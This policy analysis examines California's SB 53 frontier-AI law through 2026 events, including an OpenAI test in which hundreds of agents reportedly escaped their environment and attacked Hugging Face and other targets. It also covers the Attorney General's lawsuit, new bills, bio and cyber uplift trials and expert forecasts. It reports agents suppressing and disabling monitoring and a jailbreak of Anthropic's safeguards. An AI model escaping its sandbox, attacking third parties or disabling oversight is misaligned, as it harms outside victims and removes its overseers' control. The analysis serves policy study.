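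The clause on deception is more open to dispute than this explanation suggests, and a court could reasonably decide either way. The clause does not require harm, and it excludes only tests designed to provoke deception against the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and the agents went far beyond it. The state would still have had to show that the agents used deception, which is different from breaking through a barrier, and that their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

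The gap also limits what the public learns. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but a company whose AI does the hacking has no equivalent public duty. Even a report under SB 53 would have been confidential. The public might never have learned about the attack if the victim had not noticed it or if OpenAI had chosen not to confirm its role. When KQED published its account, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed a model's escape from its test environment. The others may have had no such incidents or may have chosen not to disclose them.

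SB 53's other duties still applied to OpenAI, but the law did not require a report of this attack. New York's law copies most of California's definitions, so it may have the same gap when its duties begin in 2027.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that his work was not finished. By September, Pho reported, Wiener was saying that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in rejecting SB 1047 for a narrower bill.

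### From subpoena to lawsuit

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. His office accused OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without safeguards the company knew were necessary (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

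The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. Xinhua puts the number at about 700. According to the state, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping the test environment and misusing other organisations' computers. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed or attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

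OpenAI has not conceded these claims, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify when agents depart from their instructions.

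OpenAI and the state also disagree about whether the company cooperated with the investigation. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. The state alleges that the company stonewalled, answering its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both counts use the same definition, the public knew of at most a third of the cases. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the public about any of them. The Attorney General obtained the larger number through investigative powers that predate the publication duty.

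### What the lawsuit relies on

The complaint's title page cites two legal bases, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets a court order someone to stop interfering with rights that a whole community shares. The state does not mention SB 53 or the Preparedness Framework by name in the opening paragraphs, which summarise its case.

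A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because a plaintiff can prove an "unlawful" practice by showing that the company broke another statute. But California could have sued over unfair practices and public nuisance even if SB 53 had never passed.

OpenAI's public statements matter a great deal to the case. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly made misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which it does not identify in the opening paragraphs. The Midas Project made a similar argument in February. A prosecutor can compare a company's conduct with its public promises, whether they appear in a legally required framework or a blog post.

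Bonta also uses OpenAI's more candid publications against it. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a research report, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These publications helped outsiders understand the danger, and SB 53 did not obviously require either. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that publishing less is safer. But the lawyer might also conclude that false assurances are the bigger liability, since the main accusation is that OpenAI described its safeguards as better than they were.

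The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and remove the nuisance. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, the state would have to prove 200 violations by each defendant to collect $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court orders could cost OpenAI much more than the fines because they could change how it tests every future model.

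The different outcomes in February and November suggest what the state needs before it will act. Critics in February had a disputed sentence and a possible missing safeguard but no victim, whereas in November the state had a victim, an admission that the agents had carried out the attack, and a count of other incidents from its own investigation. Two cases don't establish a rule, and the state may have investigated the February complaint in secret. But if the state acts only after an attack, the law is of limited use in preventing catastrophes.

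Private groups have sued too. In November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so the nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law.

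Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. They cite Anthropic's warning to investors, in its registration for a share sale, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law required Anthropic to disclose its risks to investors, so a disclosure duty did supply evidence here, but not the one in SB 53. A warning that a technology is dangerous also doesn't prove that a company handled it unlawfully.

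### AB 1 and SB 27

California's government responded to the events of 2026 with proposals for much stronger rules. In November, Newsom's administration published a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, lawmakers introduced two bills. According to *RTFB*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), the bills implement the report's recommendations and in places go further. Bonta sponsors both bills with Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the groups behind SB 53.

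Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Companies would still have to publish frameworks, but the state would assign evaluators to work inside the large developers. The bill would also lower the computing threshold for covered models from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. It would add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little human involvement, to the catastrophic risks that companies must address.

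According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a California bill would require developers to assess and address severe threats both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services, which now receives incident reports, could order a company to suspend the training, use or release of a model. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections.

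AB 1 addresses several of the problems in the two OpenAI cases. An evaluator inside the company could have checked in February whether OpenAI had the disputed safeguards, and in July could have seen records of earlier escapes. The state would choose the evaluator, which would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company hires its own auditor. But an evaluator would still need a clear standard to decide what an ambiguous clause requires. And because the attack happened during a safety test, requiring more testing would make companies safer only if they also ran the tests securely.

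SB 27, State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go further. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among risk reduction, research and development, and serving customers. Independent checkers would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit how much computing power companies use for frontier research and could delay their internal use of models that automate AI research. Companies would also have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risk.

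The monthly reports would resemble successful disclosure schemes in other industries more than safety frameworks do, because they would contain verified numbers that readers could compare. But the share of computing power devoted to safety is an indirect measure of safety. A company could raise it by relabelling ordinary research as safety work or by running tests that use a lot of computing power but find little. Mowshowitz supports both bills and reports that several employees of leading AI companies do too, but one OpenAI employee who likes AB 1 worries about basing limits on shares of computing power.

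Neither bill is law, and both will probably change. According to Newsweek, the draft federal law that would override state rules on AI development for three years could block some of the bills' requirements.

The bills can be read as a success for disclosure. Supporters of SB 53 argued that it would give legislators evidence for better laws, and the state proposed a stronger law within a year. The published frameworks let critics point to specific commitments and ask whether OpenAI had kept them. The February dispute showed that nobody could settle such a question promptly, and AB 1 would put evaluators in a position to answer it. SB 53 also supplied the definitions, public duties and state office that AB 1 builds on, which probably made the new bill quicker to write.

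On a less favourable reading, legislators proposed the bills because disclosure had failed. OpenAI had published its framework, but its agents still attacked another company. Hugging Face discovered the attack, OpenAI disclosed its role without a legal duty to, and the Attorney General needed a subpoena to learn about most of the other incidents. Legislators also knew before SB 53 took effect that it lacked outside verification, because they had removed mandatory audits from the bill.

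The timing gives more support to the second reading. Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 would have been far outside the range of acceptable policy a year earlier, but that events have since made that range out of date. The most prominent of those events was an attack that became public by other means. But Illinois passed its audit requirement before anyone outside the companies knew of the attack, so at least one state had already decided that publication was not enough. It is unclear whether Illinois lawmakers learned this from the published frameworks or accepted the critics' earlier arguments.

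## Safeguard tests and threat reports: how much cyber and biological misuse the frameworks can prevent

Following a framework prevents misuse only if the company's safeguards stop people who want to cause harm and those people depend on the company's models. If they can download an equally good model without safeguards, even a perfect filter makes little difference. Researchers study biological misuse mainly through trials with volunteers. Cyberattackers already use AI, so security agencies can see which models they choose.

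### How much models help novices in biology

The largest public trial in a real laboratory found that AI gave beginners little help, if any. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The volunteers received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

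So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and got further through most of the steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The low end of that range would mean that AI was a hindrance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

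AI helps much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat specialists working without AI on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice directing them, so a more skilled user might have got better results.

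A model can explain a procedure but can't carry it out in a laboratory, which may account for much of the difference between the two trials. In the laboratory trial, the models also often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, so people with AI were no more likely to order the right materials, although they placed their first orders sooner.

Trials like these put an upper limit on what a safeguard can achieve, because attackers blocked by a perfect filter could still use the internet. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, a perfect filter would prevent about 29% of the successes that people would have had with AI. The table repeats this calculation for other trials, including Anthropic's 2025 trials of two Claude models, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

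| Trial | Setting | Performance with AI, relative to without | Most that a perfect filter could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | 1.4 times (0.74 to 2.62) | 29% (0% to 62%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | On screen | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) | 76% (62% to 85%) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Planning | 2.53 times | 60% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Planning | 1.70 times | 41% |

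The last three rows hold only if better answers and plans increase actual success in the same proportion, which the laboratory result makes doubtful.

However, the laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved since. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%.

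Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview also describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no experience with bioweapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. But Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 as notable, which the group did not reach, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

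The trial was so small that chance could have greatly affected its results. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, while an earlier group using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6. The newer model may not have been worse, since the earlier group had an extra day to use its 16 hours. A company that relies on such trials to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold could get a different answer by repeating them.

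### What the biological safeguards stop

Anthropic protected Mythos Preview with real-time filters that check conversations for dangerous biology, and restricted who could get an exemption. It also relied on security against theft of the model weights and on rewards for reporting ways around the filters on its public models. The company judged that these measures made the risk of someone using the model to produce a known biological or chemical weapon "very low but not negligible".

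The trials with volunteers can't confirm that judgment, because researchers usually switch such safeguards off to see what a model can do. Hong and colleagues used models without safety filters, and Anthropic gave its biologists a version of Mythos Preview that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure how dangerous a model would be without them, but it doesn't measure how much of that danger the safeguards prevent.

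Zhang and colleagues left the companies' safeguards on, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. The figure is worrying but doesn't show that the strongest filters fail. Much of the information has legitimate uses, so a good filter should let some of it through. Participants could also switch to another model if one refused, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced its stricter protections. The result is better evidence about the ordinary safeguards of 2025, and about how little one company's filter achieves when other companies' models provide the same information.

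Comparing different companies' filters would require a common test. *BioTIER* (2026) offers one for refusals, the simplest kind of safeguard. It also cites a June 2026 proposal by the Centre for the Governance of AI for a common standard for biological safeguards in general. SB 53 doesn't require companies to use any such test.

A filter also prevents misuse only if the company turns it on, which depends on how the company interprets its thresholds. Anthropic's higher threshold for biology applied to models that could "significantly help" skilled groups make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. In the system card, the company acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such groups significant help by making them more productive in general. It said it had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert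 and would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy.

Like OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic found that a threshold could cover more than it had intended once a model came near it. Anthropic had a reasonable case, since a threshold that every useful model crosses can't distinguish the dangerous ones. But its reading also let it avoid the higher threshold's requirements, and Anthropic itself decided which reading was right.

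### What cyberattackers used in 2026

Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, AI companies' own security analyses indicated that criminals and groups associated with governments were using AI in cyberattacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software built for security testing that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

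Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that training, and the developer can't see how they use the model. Frameworks that rely on filters and monitoring offer almost no protection once attackers have the weights.

Illegal resellers sell access to a company's model without the company's permission. Safeguards can still help because the model runs on the company's computers and can refuse a request no matter who sends it. But identity checks and account bans work poorly because the company knows the reseller's account but not who is using it. A company that promises in its framework to verify users of risky abilities should therefore also explain there how it finds resellers.

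The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that the AI tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect. Ordinary good security could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. Updating software and removing forgotten passwords probably protects a hospital from this kind of attack more than any AI company's framework does.

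These observations don't show how often AI could cause a catastrophe. The NCSC described a trend in attacks, most of which presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage. But one of the attack tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The agency's warnings also grew stronger within weeks. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that at the start of November officials pointed to a surge in the number of software flaws vendors were finding, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. A month later the agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Evidence about which models attackers use could go out of date just as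 quickly.

### The restricted release of Mythos

A company can also prevent misuse by limiting who gets the model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that the company gave access to a group of organisations including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so they could test their products first. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing.

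Restricting access was a far stronger step than adding a filter. A filter has to recognise a harmful request among millions of legitimate ones, and a request to find a flaw can look the same whether the sender wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. A company that restricts access can choose its customers by what they are likely to do with the answers. It also gives up most of the model's potential sales, so the step is hard to dismiss as a gesture.

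Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The thresholds in that policy covered biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research. The company treated cyberattacks in a separate part of the document. It also concluded that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

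The footnote doesn't mention SB 53 or the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with it. But SB 53 has no rule against releasing a dangerous model, and Anthropic gave the model's hacking ability as the main reason for its decision. The publication duty may have had a small indirect influence, for instance by making managers think about how they would explain a general release, but no public evidence shows that it did.

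The law may have had more influence on what Anthropic told the public. Mythos Preview was the first model for which the company published a system card without making the model generally available. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model and may have applied here, since outside organisations could use the model. But Anthropic wrote that documenting the model was important for preparing later releases, and it had published system cards for years before the law.

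The restriction lasted about two months for models of this class. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June with added safeguards. Someone then found a way around the safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that took Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 off the market. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned by 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

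How much protection that figure represents depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Someone who needs a single answer and tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it. Someone who needs 50 answers would need about 5,000 attempts, which gives the company many chances to notice and close the account. The figure also covers only the technique Anthropic already knew about.

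The episode is one of the clearest cases in 2026 of outside pressure strengthening a safeguard. Pressure from the federal government led to a specific repair within weeks. The government could stop sales, while readers of Anthropic's framework had no comparable power.

### Models that the laws don't reach

Safeguards at the largest American companies protect the public only from people who need those companies' models. Attackers have several alternatives.

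| Reason a model escapes | Models or developers affected | What SB 53 still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | General-purpose models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, and specialised models of any size | None of the duties for frontier models |
| Revenue | Frontier developers with $500 million or less a year | A short transparency report and incident reports, but no framework |
| Country | Developers with no staff or assets in California, perhaps including some Chinese companies | Possibly every duty on paper, with little means of enforcement |
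| Downloadable weights | Copies that other people run and alter | The original developer's duties, which don't keep safeguards on the copies |

Open-weight models from China fall into the last two groups and perhaps sometimes the first two. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress relied on abilities extracted from American models. If so, a developer can copy part of what a protected model can do without copying its safeguards or stealing its weights.

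The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure using a different index. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in early 2026, and the newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five. These estimates measure different things, but all put the current gap well below a year.

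A short gap can still mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving fast. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of their tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measured whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so attackers who needed the strongest model that summer could not download it.

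Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, so anyone could download a model close to Mythos 5 in cyber capability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests of both models on three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI had used before. Neither model completed the hardest network, and Anthropic had a more capable model by November.

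These dates allow a rough estimate of coverage. From June to November, an attacker who wanted Mythos 5's level of ability apparently had to get past a closed company's safeguards. Suppose that this level remains dangerous for two years, until defenders have adapted to it. The safeguards would then cover 5 of the 24 months, or 21%. If defenders needed only one year, the figure would be 42%. The one-year and two-year periods are invented, but they show that coverage depends on how quickly defenders adapt as well as on how far open models lag.

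Coverage is higher for attacks that need the newest abilities, because the leading companies control each new generation of models at first. It is close to zero for attacks that an older open model can carry out, which seems to describe much of what the NCSC saw. The earlier illustrative calculation assumed that covered models account for 60% of all catastrophic risk. That might be realistic for catastrophes that only a frontier model could help to cause, but it looks too high for today's cyberattacks. If the share were 20%, the calculated fall in total risk would be 1% instead of 3%.

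Open models can also weaken the safeguards at companies that do have frameworks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer ran in November, before releasing its model Beam. The trial tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did, and Reflection used the result to judge how much risk Beam would add. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant.

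Reflection had a sensible reason to compare Beam with Kimi K3, because blocking an answer that anyone can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But this kind of comparison, like similar clauses in several large companies' frameworks, lowers the standard whenever a more capable open model is released, so the danger a company accepts can increase every few months.

### Whether a few months are enough

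The best reply to this problem is that early safeguards don't have to last. If leading companies keep a dangerous ability from attackers for six months, defenders can use the time to prepare. The programmer Simon Willison accepted this argument when Anthropic restricted Mythos. He pointed out that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

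Cybersecurity defenders do appear to use the time. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. An attacker who downloads a capable model six months after a flaw is fixed can't exploit it if the victim has installed the update.

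Many victims won't have installed the patch. The NCSC's account of the attacks is largely about organisations that had neglected basic security, and extra months help them only if they act. Another of the agency's officials, David Chismon, warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature. The extra time that safeguards provide therefore helps large software makers most, and is less useful to a small hospital or water company that runs old systems.

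A few months help defenders less in biology, where they can't remove a weakness by sending out an update. Stockpiling protective equipment, building systems that detect outbreaks early and expanding vaccine production all take longer. But some barriers hold whatever model an attacker uses. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and in Anthropic's tests Mythos Preview could not reliably design sequences that both worked and passed such screening. An open model also doesn't supply laboratory skill, which most volunteers in the 2025 trial failed to acquire in eight weeks.

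Delay also helps only if someone knows when it will end. AISI argues that the gap between closed and open models gives advance notice of when an ability will become available without safeguards. Published test results can add to that notice. If a company reports in April that its model can break into well-defended systems, a bank can expect criminals to have something similar by winter and prepare. This may be one of the more practical benefits of mandatory transparency reports, although it comes from the test results, not the framework's safeguards.

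### Safeguards that came before the law

AI companies introduced most of the important safeguards against misuse without being required to publish their safety frameworks. In May 2025, four months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, including filters for biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with volunteers were one reason.

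Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies, not only Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were following their own if-then rules. If these safeguards prevent an attack in 2027, the voluntary system will deserve the credit for introducing them, though SB 53 may have helped keep them in place.

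Publishing the voluntary frameworks may have contributed to the filters, although confidential plans could have led to the same ones. The dates show only that these companies did not need a publication requirement to adopt them.

A legal duty could still matter later, when a company has more reason to drop a safeguard. Filters sometimes block legitimate scientists, and rivals that offer open models have no such filters. SB 53 would require a company to justify dropping a filter that it had promised in its legally required framework, but a company that had promised only "appropriate safeguards" could replace a strong filter with a weak one without explanation.

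A company that added safeguards only after the law took effect would be better evidence for the publication duty. xAI comes closest, since it added filters and monitoring against cyberattacks to its framework in June 2026. But xAI also considered the danger greater by then, which would have been a reason to add them even without the law.

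## Surveys and forecasts: what experts expect publication and safeguards to achieve

No survey appears to have asked experts directly how much a law like SB 53 would reduce catastrophic risk. Researchers have asked experts how much particular safeguards would lower the risk of an epidemic, and which measures against AI risks they believe in. The answers bear on SB 53 only indirectly, because the law lets companies choose most of their safeguards.

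### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most detailed forecasts come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

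| Assumption | Yearly risk, median expert |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points. With AI, experts would expect an epidemic about once in 80 years without the safeguards and once in 250 years with them.

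Under the safeguards, frontier models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download the weights, and developers would have to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

SB 53 requires none of these measures. A company may publish its model weights and decide for itself whether its safeguards include protection against jailbreaks. The law doesn't cover sellers of synthetic DNA. The 0.4% figure is also for measures by AI companies and DNA sellers together, so it doesn't show how much AI companies could achieve alone.

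The earlier illustrative calculation used a 50% cut in risk from an adequate safeguard. The experts' forecasts imply a 68% cut from the whole package, which would raise the calculated fall in total risk from 3% to about 4%. But these forecasts are for a world where the safeguards are already in place, so they don't measure how often the publication duty makes a company adopt one.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar result with a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. It estimated that the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled many more science graduates to make dangerous viruses. The two results are not fully independent, because Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute also helped run the report's forecasting survey.

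### How the forecasters did when someone could check

Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the yearly risk was then 1.5%, five times their baseline.

A later panel disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed that mark. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Because the panels differed, this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but the first panel may well have read too much into a test of written answers.

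Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices attempted tasks involved in making a virus. The forecasters estimated what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
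| All forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts in the first study underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, while forecasters in this one overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. Both errors make sense if AI's ability to answer questions about laboratory work is a poor predictor of how much it helps someone do that work. A company that sets its capability threshold by such a test could therefore add a safeguard earlier than necessary, which is safer than adding it too late.

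The result changed forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected AI to become more helpful, but slowly. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030.

Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical trial with more alarming results, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median forecast probability of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The risk rose by less than the fivefold gain in laboratory success, presumably because an attacker also needs the intent, the materials and a way to spread the virus. On these numbers, a filter that eliminated this gain would cut the risk by a little more than half.

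### Where publication ranked among other measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that developers of large models could take. The experts rated each measure against four kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination. They answered in August 2024, about a year before SB 53 became law.

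| Measure | Agree it would effectively reduce CBRN risks | Chose it among their ten | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 91% | 55% | Confidential reports of a narrow class of incidents |
| Third-party audits before release | 87% | 64% | Nothing, but companies must describe any use of outside evaluators |
| Risk assessments before release | 86% | 53% | Assessments that the company designs, with a public summary |
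| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 84% | 42% | Nothing specific |
| Intolerable risk thresholds set by a third party | 78% | 45% | Thresholds that the company sets |
| Whistleblower protections | 75% | 54% | Protection for staff who work on the most serious risks |
| Public disclosure of how companies make high-stakes decisions | 67% | 32% | Disclosure of internal governance |

The last measure is the closest to publishing a framework, and it did worst of the seven. Of all 27 measures, only seven appeared in fewer experts' top tens. The law's fullest requirement is thus built around a measure that experts considered useful but secondary, while several measures they preferred were left out or narrowed. An earlier list by Uuk and colleagues also included publishing risk assessment results, which is much closer to SB 53's transparency reports. The final 27 did not list it separately, so its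 ranking is unknown.

Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This probably made publication look less useful, because outside readers matter most when the regulator is weak or understaffed. Bommasani and colleagues favour public-facing transparency partly because governments have limited resources and journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice harm. With a competent regulator, an expert has less reason to use one of ten votes on disclosure. The same assumption makes audits look more useful, since it removes the shortage of qualified auditors that Illinois may face.

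The percentages are the share of experts who agreed, not the size of the effect they expected. If all 76 thought a measure would cut the risk by 1%, it would score 100%. If half thought another measure would cut the risk by 80% and the rest thought it useless, it would score only 50%, although it would be the better choice, with an average expected reduction of 40%.

The panel was also small and partly self-selected. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, and 76, a quarter, replied. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied, so the panel included few of the people who would have to carry out the measures. Only 12 of the respondents specialised in CBRN risks, though all of them rated measures against those risks. Rishi Bommasani worked on both this survey and the California report, which recommended a similar mix of measures.

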